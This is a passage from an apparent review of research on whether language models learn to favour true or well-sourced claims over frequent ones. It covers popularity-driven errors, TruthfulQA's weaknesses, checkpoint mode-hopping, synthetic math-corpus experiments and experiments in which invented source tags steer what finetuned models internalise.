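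In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six chat models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They had no access to the training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its link to the film, song or player in the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. The table gives the range across the five open models in the study.

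| Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answer more popular than the right one | Wrong answer shares more articles with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of films | 21–72% | 48–64% | about 5–10% |
| Performers of songs | 12–36% | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Birthplaces of players | 4–13% | 69–79% | 33–47% |

The last column is the closest to claim frequency, and for films it explains few of the mistakes. For four of the five open models, the typical wrong director never appeared in the same Wikipedia article as the film. There may have been no document that made the wrong claim, so it is hard to attribute these errors to a common claim outnumbering a rarer one. The models were apparently guessing, and a well-known name is a natural guess. For birthplaces, guessing a big city may even be sensible, since more players come from big cities. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150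 different cities. But its wrong film directors tended to be more obscure than the right ones, so popularity doesn't explain all the errors either.

Ni and colleagues also examined relation specificity, the number of articles that link the question to its right answer divided by the popularity of the subject. Among questions with a similar number of linking articles, models were more accurate when specificity was high. Three documents that give a bridge's opening date would therefore help more if the bridge is obscure than if it is famous for other reasons. This suggests that accuracy depends on both the raw count of a fact and its share of the corpus's material about the subject. This share differs from the one in frequency matching because it also counts material that may have nothing to do with when the bridge opened.

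The models were also confident when they were wrong, giving the words of their wrong answers an average probability of about 77% across the questions. For songs and, less strongly, for films, this confidence tended to be higher when the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more articles. Birthplaces showed little or no such link.

Ni and colleagues then trained a small network that used a model's confidence and the popularity data to estimate whether an answer was right. Average confidence in wrong answers fell to 25%. Most of that drop came from rescaling the confidence, since a standard method that doesn't use popularity brought it down to 31%. But popularity did raise the proportion of answers that the network correctly classified as right or wrong, from 77% to 84%. Wikipedia's article counts therefore contained information about which answers were right that the models' confidence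 did not reflect. A model that had learned which claims have good support should have had lower confidence in its popular wrong answers.

### Questions with a popular wrong answer

For most trivia questions, the most common answer is also the right one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the misconception questions that Joshi and colleagues later used, which fall into 38 categories. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other tasks. Lin and colleagues expected this because a model that imitates human text more closely should also repeat more of its misconceptions.

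The result fits frequency matching but is weak evidence for it. Lin and colleagues chose misconceptions that many people hold, but these may not be the most frequent claims in a corpus. Web pages often mention a common myth to correct it, so the true answer may well be more common for some of the questions. A model could still give the false answer to those questions because they are worded like posts on a forum where people believe the myth. If so, larger models did worse because they were better at recognising the kind of text they were continuing.

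Scores today are hard to interpret for other reasons. A model could game the original multiple-choice version by looking for the odd one out among the options. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version with two answers per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models approach the human score on it. But they also trained a very simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. It picked out true answers with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions. In May 2026 the top score on one public leaderboard was 67%, from a model with only eight billion weights, though the leaderboard measures something slightly different.

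Negation was the most useful feature, because the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. *BenchMarker* (2026) found a similar weakness, as 83% of the questions could be solved from the answer choices alone. Accuracy was 83% on those questions and 50% on the rest. A high score may therefore reflect a preference for cautious, negative answers as much as knowledge of the truth.

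The models that score well have also had extensive training after pretraining. Joshi and colleagues found that finetuning a model on truthful answers to some questions makes it more truthful on other topics, and companies have good reason to do similar finetuning. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so its questions may also have influenced that training. The improvement since then is therefore weak evidence about what a base model would assert.

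Chat training can also affect the counts for rare facts. According to Badhe and colleagues, it teaches models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, and it can make their confidence in rare facts less reliable. If researchers score a refusal as a mistake, a chat model will appear to know fewer rare facts than its base model. Kang and Choi, and Liu and colleagues, tested GPT-J and OLMo-7B without chat training, so their results are better evidence about pretraining than results from the chat models that Ni and colleagues used.

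### Truth and plausibility during pretraining

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on base models at many points during pretraining. The models were two sizes each of OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers have released both the training data and the intermediate versions, called checkpoints. One test measured whether a model tracks what is true or only what sounds true. The prompt contained obvious claims labeled "True" or "False", such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label either one of 287 claims that sound false but are true (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) or one of 277 common misconceptions (frogs are reptiles).

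Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during training rather than improving steadily, and some checkpoints labelled claims by plausibility after earlier ones had labelled them by truth. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and found it in several other tests. The clearest figures come from an arithmetic test in which the answers in the prompt happened to go up by one each time. The larger OLMo3 model solved 81% of the new problems after 2.17 trillion tokens. After 2.19 trillion it continued the sequence instead and solved none, and after 2.21 trillion it solved 82%. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the failures were not simply due to bad checkpoints.

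Claim frequency does not easily explain the swings. The training data were in random order, and the checkpoints in the arithmetic example are only about 1% of the training apart, so the share of documents supporting any common misconception can hardly have changed between them. Yet neighbouring checkpoints can behave very differently, which suggests that a model has more than one way of responding to the same prompt and that small changes in the weights can decide which one it uses. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with shallower ones for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevail. When they continued training on data selected to favour one kind of behaviour in the arithmetic test, the model settled into that behaviour. Across the tests as a whole, larger models tracked the underlying task more often, in contrast to the early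 TruthfulQA result.

Still, the truth test doesn't show a model choosing between sources. Obvious examples fit two tasks, labelling what is true and labelling what sounds true, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model was doing the second. Wen and colleagues also did not count how many documents support each claim. The test does show that a model can have the right answer in its weights and fail to use it a little later. Testing only the finished model could therefore mislead about what pretraining favours, at least for claims where the truth differs from what sounds true.

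### Why counts can't separate frequency from reliability

If Kandpal and colleagues had applied their method to the bridge, they would have counted the three encyclopedia entries that give 1934, the right answer, and ignored the ten forum posts. A second bridge with three correct documents and no incorrect ones would have had the same count, so their results would have put the two in the same group. Yet frequency matching predicts the right answer with a probability of 23% for the first bridge and 100% for the second. Their method would also have counted a forum post that said "1931, not 1934 as the encyclopedia has it" as support for 1934.

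A more basic difficulty is that frequently stated facts also tend to have good sources. If thousands of web pages give the capital of France, encyclopedias, textbooks and newspapers give it as well. Data from Kandpal and colleagues show how closely frequency and good sourcing go together. The researchers ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora and compared the rankings. The correlations, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 between Wikipedia and the other four corpora, and from 0.94 to 0.97 among those four.

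A model that learned facts only from encyclopedia entries would still be more accurate on questions with more relevant documents in C4, because questions with many relevant documents there usually have many in Wikipedia too. Its results would look much like those of a model that simply follows frequency, so the counts are equally compatible with strong source weighting and with no source weighting.

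The choice of questions makes this worse. Ni and colleagues, for example, took their right answers from Wikidata, a database closely tied to Wikipedia, so the answers they count as right come from a fairly reliable source. The right answer to a typical question from such a set is probably also the most common one and the one that agrees best with other documents. If so, frequency matching, source weighting and consistency all predict the same answer.

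Separating the effects of frequency and reliability would take questions on which most documents are wrong and the better sources are right. For each question, someone would have to find the documents that assert each answer, which is much harder than finding documents that mention two names, and then judge how reliable their sources are. None of the counts described here does this. *Where Knowledge Collides* mentions a dataset of real disputes, DynamicQA (2024), which showed that models are less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones. Frequency matching predicts this when documents are divided, but a model that weighed good sources on both sides would also be uncertain.

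Researchers who write the training data themselves avoid this problem, because they can set the ratio of right to wrong answers and leave out sources.

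## Models trained from scratch on contradictory answers

Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. All the solutions have the same layout and style, so the text contains no clues to their source. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, relied on comparisons that exaggerated the models' preference for correct solutions. The current version, from November 2026, corrects this measure and withdraws three of the original claims.

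### One correct and one wrong solution per problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in algebra, calculus and arithmetic, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version, each wrong solution contains a random error, a plausible but incorrect result at one step. In another, the wrong solutions follow a coherent false rule, the same one for every problem of a given type. The table shows both kinds of error for "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x".

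| Solution | First step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | 6x + 15 | 2x + 11 |
| Coherent false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c | 6x + 5 | 2x + 5 |

Krestnikov trained four models on this corpus, with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters trained on separate, larger sets of problems. In a second small corpus, each problem appears with only one solution, which is correct half the time.

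### Why comparing with one wrong answer misleads

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong solution from the training data. A model with no preference is bound to score 50% only if there is just one way to be wrong.

Suppose there are N ways to get a problem wrong and a model has learned only the frequencies. Half the solutions are correct, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. It has no way to predict which error will appear, so it divides the remaining 0.5 equally and gives each wrong answer 0.5/N. With N = 10, each wrong answer gets 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong answer the researcher compares it with, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives a total probability of 0.5 to wrong answers.

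Comparing the probabilities themselves, instead of counting wins, has the same flaw. Of the probability that the correct answer and the chosen error have between them, the correct answer's share is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/N) = N / (N + 1)

which is 91% for N = 10, and 50% only for N = 1.

Krestnikov instead compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that the error generator can produce:

aggregate share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong₁) + … + p(wrong_N)]

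For the frequency-matching model with ten possible errors, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, and it is 0.5 for any other N. It is also 0.5 if the model has memorised which wrong answer appeared with a problem, because that answer then gets all of the remaining 0.5. The null value is therefore 0.5, the result expected from a model that has learned the mathematics and has no preference.

In an experiment with the smallest model, the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Each type of problem had one or more false rules, and the corpus used one of them at random for each wrong solution. Pair accuracy was 47% with one rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. The first version of the paper concluded from results like these that a model's preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false system. But the aggregate share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with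 ten. With more rules, the model divided the probability of a wrong answer among more alternatives without moving any of it to the correct answers.

### The size of the preference

At 86 million parameters, the models' aggregate share against random errors was 59.0%, their share against the single error in the corpus was 77.6%, and their pair accuracy was 87.4%. The two pairwise measures therefore overstated the excess above 50% by a factor of three to four. A share of 59% is still a preference for correct solutions, and it is what a frequency-matching model would show if each correct solution counted as about 1.4 wrong ones.

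| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent false rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't do the mathematics spreads probability over many wrong answers, and the aggregate share counts all of them, so the low figures for the smaller models don't mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a small preference for correct answers could go unnoticed in the smallest models. Models trained on the main corpus show a preference only at 86 million parameters, while those trained on the second corpus show one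 from 12 million. The current version of the paper therefore withdraws the claim that the preference exists at every size.

Coherent false rules did much better than random errors. In the main corpus, the correct solutions had a share of 43.5% to 48.8% against them, and models did not prefer the correct solution at any size. The slight preference for coherent errors claimed in the first version was a side effect of length. Applying the false rule to the example above gives "6x + 5", which is one character shorter than "6x + 15", and an imperfect model tends to lose less probability on a shorter text. When the two solutions were equally long, the correct solutions' share in the second corpus was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

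These probabilities differ from the results a user would see if the model always gave its most probable answer. In that case, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. The gap was widest for factoring, at 70% against 38%. Neither model solved any multi-step arithmetic. The smallest model also had a gap, at 31.1% against 20.8%, although its aggregate share showed no preference.

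The majority vote that raised the chess models above their sources can explain this gap, because the correct answer can rank first without becoming more probable. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the chess models' improvement came from a small proportion of positions, which fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments.

### Wrong answers that the model can predict

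Compared with coherent rules, random errors are harder to predict, take more space to store and come in more varieties. To isolate the effect of predictability, Krestnikov fixed the set of possible wrong answers and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training data.

Each problem in this experiment involves a multiplication and had about 17.5 possible wrong answers. In the most predictable condition, the wrong answer was the correct one plus one of ten fixed offsets, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. If the digit 3 selected an offset of 4, for example, the wrong answer to 13 × 6 would be 78 + 4 = 82. In other conditions, the offset depended on the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn. In another, the wrong answer depended on the sum of all the numbers shown, a rule that no model learned. The table gives the aggregate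 share for models with 474 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

| How the data choose the wrong answer | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not run |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not run |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
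| No wrong answers | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The share was above 50% when the model couldn't predict the wrong answer, and below 50% when a single digit determined it. The sum of all the numbers also fully determines the wrong answer, but the models couldn't learn that pattern, so they treated it like random noise. Evidently, a pattern in the errors lowers the share only if the model can learn it.

The correct answer's share was only 43%, but compared with the planted wrong answer alone, it still had 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters. Much of the other 57% went to other wrong answers, which suggests that the model had only partly learned the rule for selecting the planted one. The low share might reflect a shift towards the false system, or the model might have become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov could not determine which, because the saved results contain only ratios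 of probabilities and the models no longer exist. The random and predictable conditions also used different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well.

Other tests help show whether the errors have to be consistent with one another. In one, the false rule for addition gave results one too high, while the false rule for subtraction gave results two too low. No coherent arithmetic includes both rules, yet pair accuracy was 49%, no different from chance. For this very small model, it was apparently enough that each rule was predictable within its own type of problem.

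Pair accuracy rose when the data connected a false rule to other material. In a test called chained verification, problems with coherent errors also included checks that depended on another area of mathematics. Accuracy reached 70.9% for the 3.5-million-parameter model and 60.5% for the 86-million-parameter one, compared with about 50% without the checks. The checks resemble the toll accounts that begin in 1934, which would conflict with a false opening date for the bridge. The result is the best evidence in these experiments that consistency with other documents can count against a common falsehood. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

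### What remains of the compression argument

The evidence only partly supports the argument that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. As the argument predicts, models showed no preference for the true rule over a coherent false rule of the same length. They also preferred correct answers to random errors, as predicted, at 86 million parameters and, on the second corpus, from 12 million. But the argument also implies that the preference should grow as the false system takes more space to store, and Krestnikov found no sign of this.

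The experiment with several false rules is one test of the compression argument. With ten rules, the model needs about 3.3 extra bits for each wrong answer to record which rule it follows, yet the share of correct answers fell. This is weak evidence against compression, because the experiment used only the smallest model, and the measure is too low at that size anyway. A better test used false rules that each required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, at sizes up to 86 million parameters. In the largest model, the share of correct answers against the single error in the corpus rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression argument would suggest, but the aggregate shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The apparent effect of a longer rule again came from the model's uncertainty about which error would appear.

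The rule with one constant is an exception to the general finding about coherent rules. It is a single false rule that allows only one wrong answer per problem, so the share should be 50%, but it ranged from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest and was above 50% at every size. Krestnikov points out that this rule leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has no measured explanation for the result. The result is hard to explain by either predictability or compression. This rule should be the easiest of the four to predict, so it should have done best against the correct answers, but it did worst. Some unidentified property of false rules must therefore matter too.

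A direct measurement of compression was also inconclusive. Krestnikov compressed correct and incorrect solutions with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compared the difference in size with the models' preferences in nine conditions. The correlation with pair accuracy was positive (0.67) but just short of conventional significance. Four of the nine conditions used several false rules, which artificially raise pair accuracy and make the text harder to compress. Across these four conditions and the single-rule case, the size difference correlated negatively with the aggregate share.

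Compression could still explain the preference against random errors, because predictable errors also take less space to store. The model needs no separate record of which wrong answer goes with which problem. The selection experiment therefore fits both explanations, but it rules out the simplest version of the compression explanation, in which the preference for correct answers is proportional to how much shorter their description is.

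### When wrong solutions outnumber correct ones

The experiment that varies the ratio of correct to wrong solutions is the closest match to the bridge example, with its ten posts and three entries. Pair accuracy is a fair measure for coherent errors because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The results below are for the 3.5-million-parameter model.

| Correct to wrong solutions in the data | Pairs in which the model favoured the wrong one |
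|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 72% |
| 30 to 70 | 85% |
| 20 to 80 | 90% |

The model clearly follows the majority. The 72% is the share of problems on which it favoured the wrong solution, not the probability it gave that solution, so the figure doesn't show that the model exaggerated the 60% majority. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the wrong solution a probability of 60% on every problem, and so favour it in every pair. The actual model varied from problem to problem, as a small and imperfect model would. The experiment therefore shows that a modest majority is enough to change what the model favours, but not whether its probabilities match the frequencies exactly.

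The ratio for the bridge is close to 23 to 77. If the bridge's date behaved like a coherent false rule, a model would most likely favour 1931. The comparison is imperfect because the model in the experiment could apply its false rule to thousands of problems, while the bridge's date is a single fact. But frequency seems likely to matter at least as much for a single fact, since nothing else in the data has to be consistent with it.

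For random errors, Krestnikov kept one correct solution per problem and added one, two or four wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of wrong solutions. The last column converts the 86-million-parameter model's results into a weight, the number of wrong solutions that had as much influence as one correct solution.

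| Wrong solutions per problem | Aggregate share | Null | Weight of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 50.0% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 44.9% | 33.3% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 36.1% | 20.0% | 2.3 |

The correct answer lost probability as errors became more common, but less than frequency matching predicts. The preference for correct answers appeared to grow with more noise, partly because correct and wrong solutions differed in length. When they were equally long, the weights were 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Because each condition had just two training runs, Krestnikov concludes only that the preference did not shrink.

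A weight of 2.3 would still be too low for the bridge, where each entry has to count for more than three and a third posts. The preference also depends on the errors being unpredictable, but ten posts that all give the same year are predictable. There is no good evidence about what happens when random errors make up 80% or 90% of the second corpus. The smallest model still favoured the correct solution in about 60% of pairs at those error rates, but pair accuracy is unreliable in this situation.

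### Swapped names in Wikipedia text

To see whether the results extend beyond mathematics, Krestnikov altered names, dates and numbers in half the Wikipedia paragraphs of a training set. A coherent version replaced each item the same way throughout, so every mention of Paris, for example, would become Madrid. A random version used a new replacement each time. Krestnikov then tested models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters on correct and altered versions of 2,000 paragraphs outside their training data.

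With the coherent mapping, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not favour the real names. With random replacements it was around 70%, but this figure can't be interpreted. A typical altered paragraph had eight replacements, which allows so many possible combinations that a frequency-matching model would get almost every pair right.

Using paragraphs with only one name to replace, where every alternative can be listed, did not solve this problem. There were about 2,800 alternatives per paragraph, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total probability, when a perfect model would give it nearly 100%. The aggregate share is therefore of little use for ordinary text, at least with models this small. For single-name paragraphs with a coherent swap, the share was 52.4%, which is consistent with no preference,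 but only 25 paragraphs had correct and altered versions of equal length.

If every document that mentions a subject makes the same substitution, a model can easily learn this coherent error alongside the correct version. But these models had seen only about 20,000 paragraphs and knew very little about the world. A model that had learned a lot about Paris from other text might have more trouble learning to swap it systematically with Madrid.

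### How far the results extend

Nearly all these results come from formal mathematics, in which a few rules generate an unlimited number of answers. Facts such as opening dates have much less structure, so a preference based on predictability might work differently for them. The largest model has 3.08 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained for less than one full pass over its data. Model design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model based on the older GPT-2 design had a share of 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a model of almost the same size based on the newer Qwen3 design.

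The work has one author, Krestnikov, and comprises more than 500 training runs. The code, data generators and results of individual runs are public. Three of the original claims failed when Krestnikov tested them more carefully. This is a good reason to look for similar flaws in other studies that compare a true statement with one false alternative.

The data also contain no source cues, so these experiments are not evidence for or against source weighting. They do provide a baseline for how small models behave without sources: they follow frequency when the correct answer competes with a single consistent alternative, and modestly favour the correct answer when the errors are scattered and unpredictable.

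### Other experiments that vary the mix of claims

Few other studies control the proportions of rival claims in this way, and those that come close address somewhat different questions. Abreu and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 on invented facts instead of training it from scratch, but the model could not have met those facts before. Besides varying the number of simulated experts, they varied how far each expert kept to familiar subjects. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had an expert with accuracy s in an area write down a fact from it with probability

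αs + (1 − α)

where α measures how strictly the experts keep to what they know. At α = 1, an expert with no knowledge of an area never writes about it. At α = 0.8, the same expert still writes down one fact in five.

Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its accuracy rose with α. A higher α makes true claims more frequent, so frequency matching predicts this improvement even if the model has no knowledge of who wrote what. Suppose one expert knows an area perfectly and 99 know nothing about it. At α = 1, every statement about the area comes from the one who knows it and is correct. At α = 0.8, there are about twenty wrong statements for each correct one.

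Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data with varying proportions of truthful sequences. Models trained on a higher proportion took longer to develop an internal separation between true and false sequences, but the separation still appeared when 99.9% were truthful. Results were similar with ordinary English sentences about facts such as where people work. However, the main experiments never tested a true claim against a more frequent false one, because the correct attribute would have been about 500 times as common as any particular wrong one even if half the sequences had been false.

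In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, each equation starts with a token that identifies the simulated agent who wrote it. Krestnikov's data have no such token. The experiment's false answers also follow coherent rules, such as subtracting instead of adding. In the version where truthfulness carried over to an operator that an agent had not used in training, three other agents, two truthful and one untruthful, wrote all the training equations with that operator.

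Nearly two thirds of those equations were true, yet the model still gave the false answer for an agent that had been untruthful with the other operators, so the agent's identity had more influence than the majority answer. In terms of the selection experiment, the agent's token identifies which system to use, which makes false answers as predictable as true ones. Both answers also seem to be available inside the model. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity just before it answered could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent was speaking.

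A source cue can therefore override frequency even in a very small model, but here the model was predicting what a particular agent would write. Every equation began with an agent's token in both training and testing, so the experiment does not show which answer the model would have given if no agent had been named. It also does not show whether the model learned more from the truthful agents than from the others.

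## Finetuning that teaches which source to trust

To find out whether a model learns more from a reliable source, researchers need to show the source during training and leave it out of the test questions. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), using invented sources so they could decide how often each one was right. They found that a model went on learning more from the more reliable source even when this no longer helped it predict its training text. In the 2024 version, they call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns something about how to learn though its training doesn't directly reward this.

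### The two stages

The data contain six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced each name with an alias, a random string, so a question might read "When was xyz born?" A separate document, called a definition, links each alias to the person's name. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, another random string that serves as the source cue. Pretraining can't have taught the model anything about random strings, so whatever it learns about a tag comes from the finetuning.

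In stage one, definitions with the reliable tag always name the person the question-answer pairs describe, and definitions with the unreliable tag always name someone else. If the answers about xyz fit Cleopatra, for example, an unreliable definition might identify xyz as Socrates. Definitions and questions are always in separate documents. The researchers also replaced exact years with centuries or decades, because a precise date of birth could identify a person almost as well as a definition.

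Stage two contains only definitions, for aliases and people that were not in stage one. Every definition names the right person, so the two groups differ only in their tags.

| Group | People | Definition names | Question-answer pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, reliable tag | 1,000 | The right person | Yes |
| Stage one, unreliable tag | 1,000 | The wrong person | Yes |
| Stage one, no definition | 400 | | Yes |
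| Stage two, reliable tag | 400 | The right person | No |
| Stage two, unreliable tag | 400 | The right person | No |

The main experiments used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters pretrained on the Pile. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of people into groups.

After stage one, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had seen a reliable definition than if it had seen none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had internalised some of the false definitions too, even though they made its training answers harder to predict.

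The main result came in stage two, when the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag, by a small but consistent margin. The new definitions were all accurate, so their accuracy can't explain the gap. Favouring one tag also gained the model nothing in stage two, because there were no answers to predict. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, which suggests that the tag affected how much it used a definition elsewhere rather than how well it memorised the wording.

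The gap was wider when the researchers tested this more directly by asking "What is the name of xyz?", a kind of question that never appeared in training.

The question-answer pairs correspond to the local histories in the bridge example, the third documents that mostly match the encyclopedia. They make it useful for the model to track which source is right. Stage two shows that the model can keep doing this, at least for a while, after it stops being useful. Source weighting would have to persist in this way to affect facts that only one document mentions.

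### What changes the effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues next made the tags less informative, so that definitions with the reliable tag were correct for a proportion α of people and those with the unreliable tag for 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information about accuracy, and the model ignored them and internalised definitions according to whether they agreed with the question-answer pairs. As α rose, the gap in internalisation between the two tags grew. At α = 0.95, the model internalised wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one.

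This comparison is only weak evidence that a good source can outweigh a larger amount of contrary evidence. There were five question-answer pairs about the real person for each wrong definition, but the comparison used the naming test, where the two kinds of evidence hardly compete. The definition was the only document that linked the alias to a name, and in the main experiment the model never named the person whom the question-answer pairs described.

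A small experiment with a model trained from scratch varied the amount of direct evidence. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. With 12 training questions per alias, the model showed a weak but statistically very clear preference for definitions with the reliable tag. With more questions per alias, it easily reached 99% accuracy, and the definitions no longer made a difference in either stage. This fits the expectation that a source's record helps most with facts that appear only a few times.

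Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters showed the effect. So did the larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 7B, the largest model in the study. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The model in the number experiment had just 70 million parameters, so the size at which the effect appears must depend on the difficulty of the task. Results for T5-3B, which has a different design, were mixed. The effect appeared for famous people but not for creative works, and in a version with a single training stage, accuracy fell for reasons the researchers could not identify.

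On the naming test, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, not when the alias followed the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz". Other researchers have found the same limitation in language models generally and call it the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

Putting the tag at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", is more relevant to real sources. This order produced no effect on the naming test and a weaker effect on ordinary questions. A likely reason is that the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it learns to predict "Cleopatra" without the tag as input. If the same applies in pretraining, a publisher's name at the top of an article should have more influence than one at the bottom.

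Krasheninnikov and colleagues also mixed the two stages, and the effect was about as strong. This matters for pretraining, which has no separate first stage for learning which sources are reliable. The mixed version is harder to interpret, though, because the model trains on the new definitions while it is still learning what the tags mean.

On the naming test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model had come to trust the reliable tag, because a source with no record should fall between one that is always right and one that is always wrong. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. That would explain why the new tag did better than the unreliable one, but not why it also did better than the reliable one.

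### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two mechanisms that could both operate, one when the model learns a definition and the other when it answers a question.

The first is gradient alignment. For any document, the gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition, g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias, and η the size of the step. One simple step of training on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

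−η (g_d · g_q)

The product g_d · g_q is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Learning the definition then also improves the answer. If the product is near zero, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at the question. According to this hypothesis, stage one changes the model's weights so that the product is larger for definitions with the reliable tag.

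To explain this, the researchers draw on earlier theoretical work, which found that training on small random batches of documents slightly favours weights at which different documents have similar gradients. This alignment does no harm for reliable definitions, because learning them helps the model answer correctly. With unreliable definitions, it would shift the answers towards the wrong person, so the ordinary training loss counteracts it.

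To test this, they measured gradients for the stage-two people after stage one had ended, before the model had seen any of their definitions. Both the product and the cosine similarity, which compares direction alone, were higher for the reliable tag. A third measure, the squared distance between the two gradients, showed no difference or a slight one the other way. The reason is probably that the gradients for the reliable tag were also longer, since

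‖g_d − g_q‖² = ‖g_d‖² + ‖g_q‖² − 2 (g_d · g_q)

and longer gradients can be further apart even when they point in more similar directions. The product is the quantity that determines how much a definition helps with a question, so the third measure is not a serious objection.

The theory also predicts a weaker effect with larger batches. The effect did shrink as batch size grew, and it nearly disappeared when one batch held essentially the whole training set of about 16,000 documents. But the model's general performance also fell, so the experiment can't show that the loss of alignment was responsible. The implications for pretraining are also unclear, because a pretraining batch can hold a lot of text and still be a tiny fraction of the corpus.

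If the second mechanism, selective retrieval, is at work, the model stores definitions with different tags slightly differently. In stage one, it would learn to use the reliable ones when answering questions and ignore the others. It would then store new definitions like the earlier ones with the same tag, and keep using only the reliable ones.

If the model worked this way, its internal activity during a question about xyz might contain information about which tag the definition of xyz had. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to detect this. With the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probe failed to detect the tag or whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The effect was still present in the standard order, so the model's use of a definition probably doesn't depend on first looking up its tag, though a failed probe is only modest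 evidence that the information is missing. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated", but they find a modified version plausible, in which the model searches only where reliable definitions are stored and gets noise if it finds nothing there.

Models can store some information about how they learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. A probe could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Selective retrieval could use a similar trace of a fact's source, but these experiments had no source tags.

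A simpler possible reading is that the model learns in stage one that one tag means "is" and the other "is not", which would make sense because the unreliable tag was always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by skipping stage one and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalised the "is" statements better on the naming test, but not on questions about things like the person's country. They consider the reading helpful but incomplete, because knowing what a tag means does not explain why the model would learn differently from documents that contain it.

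### Two news outlets with different records

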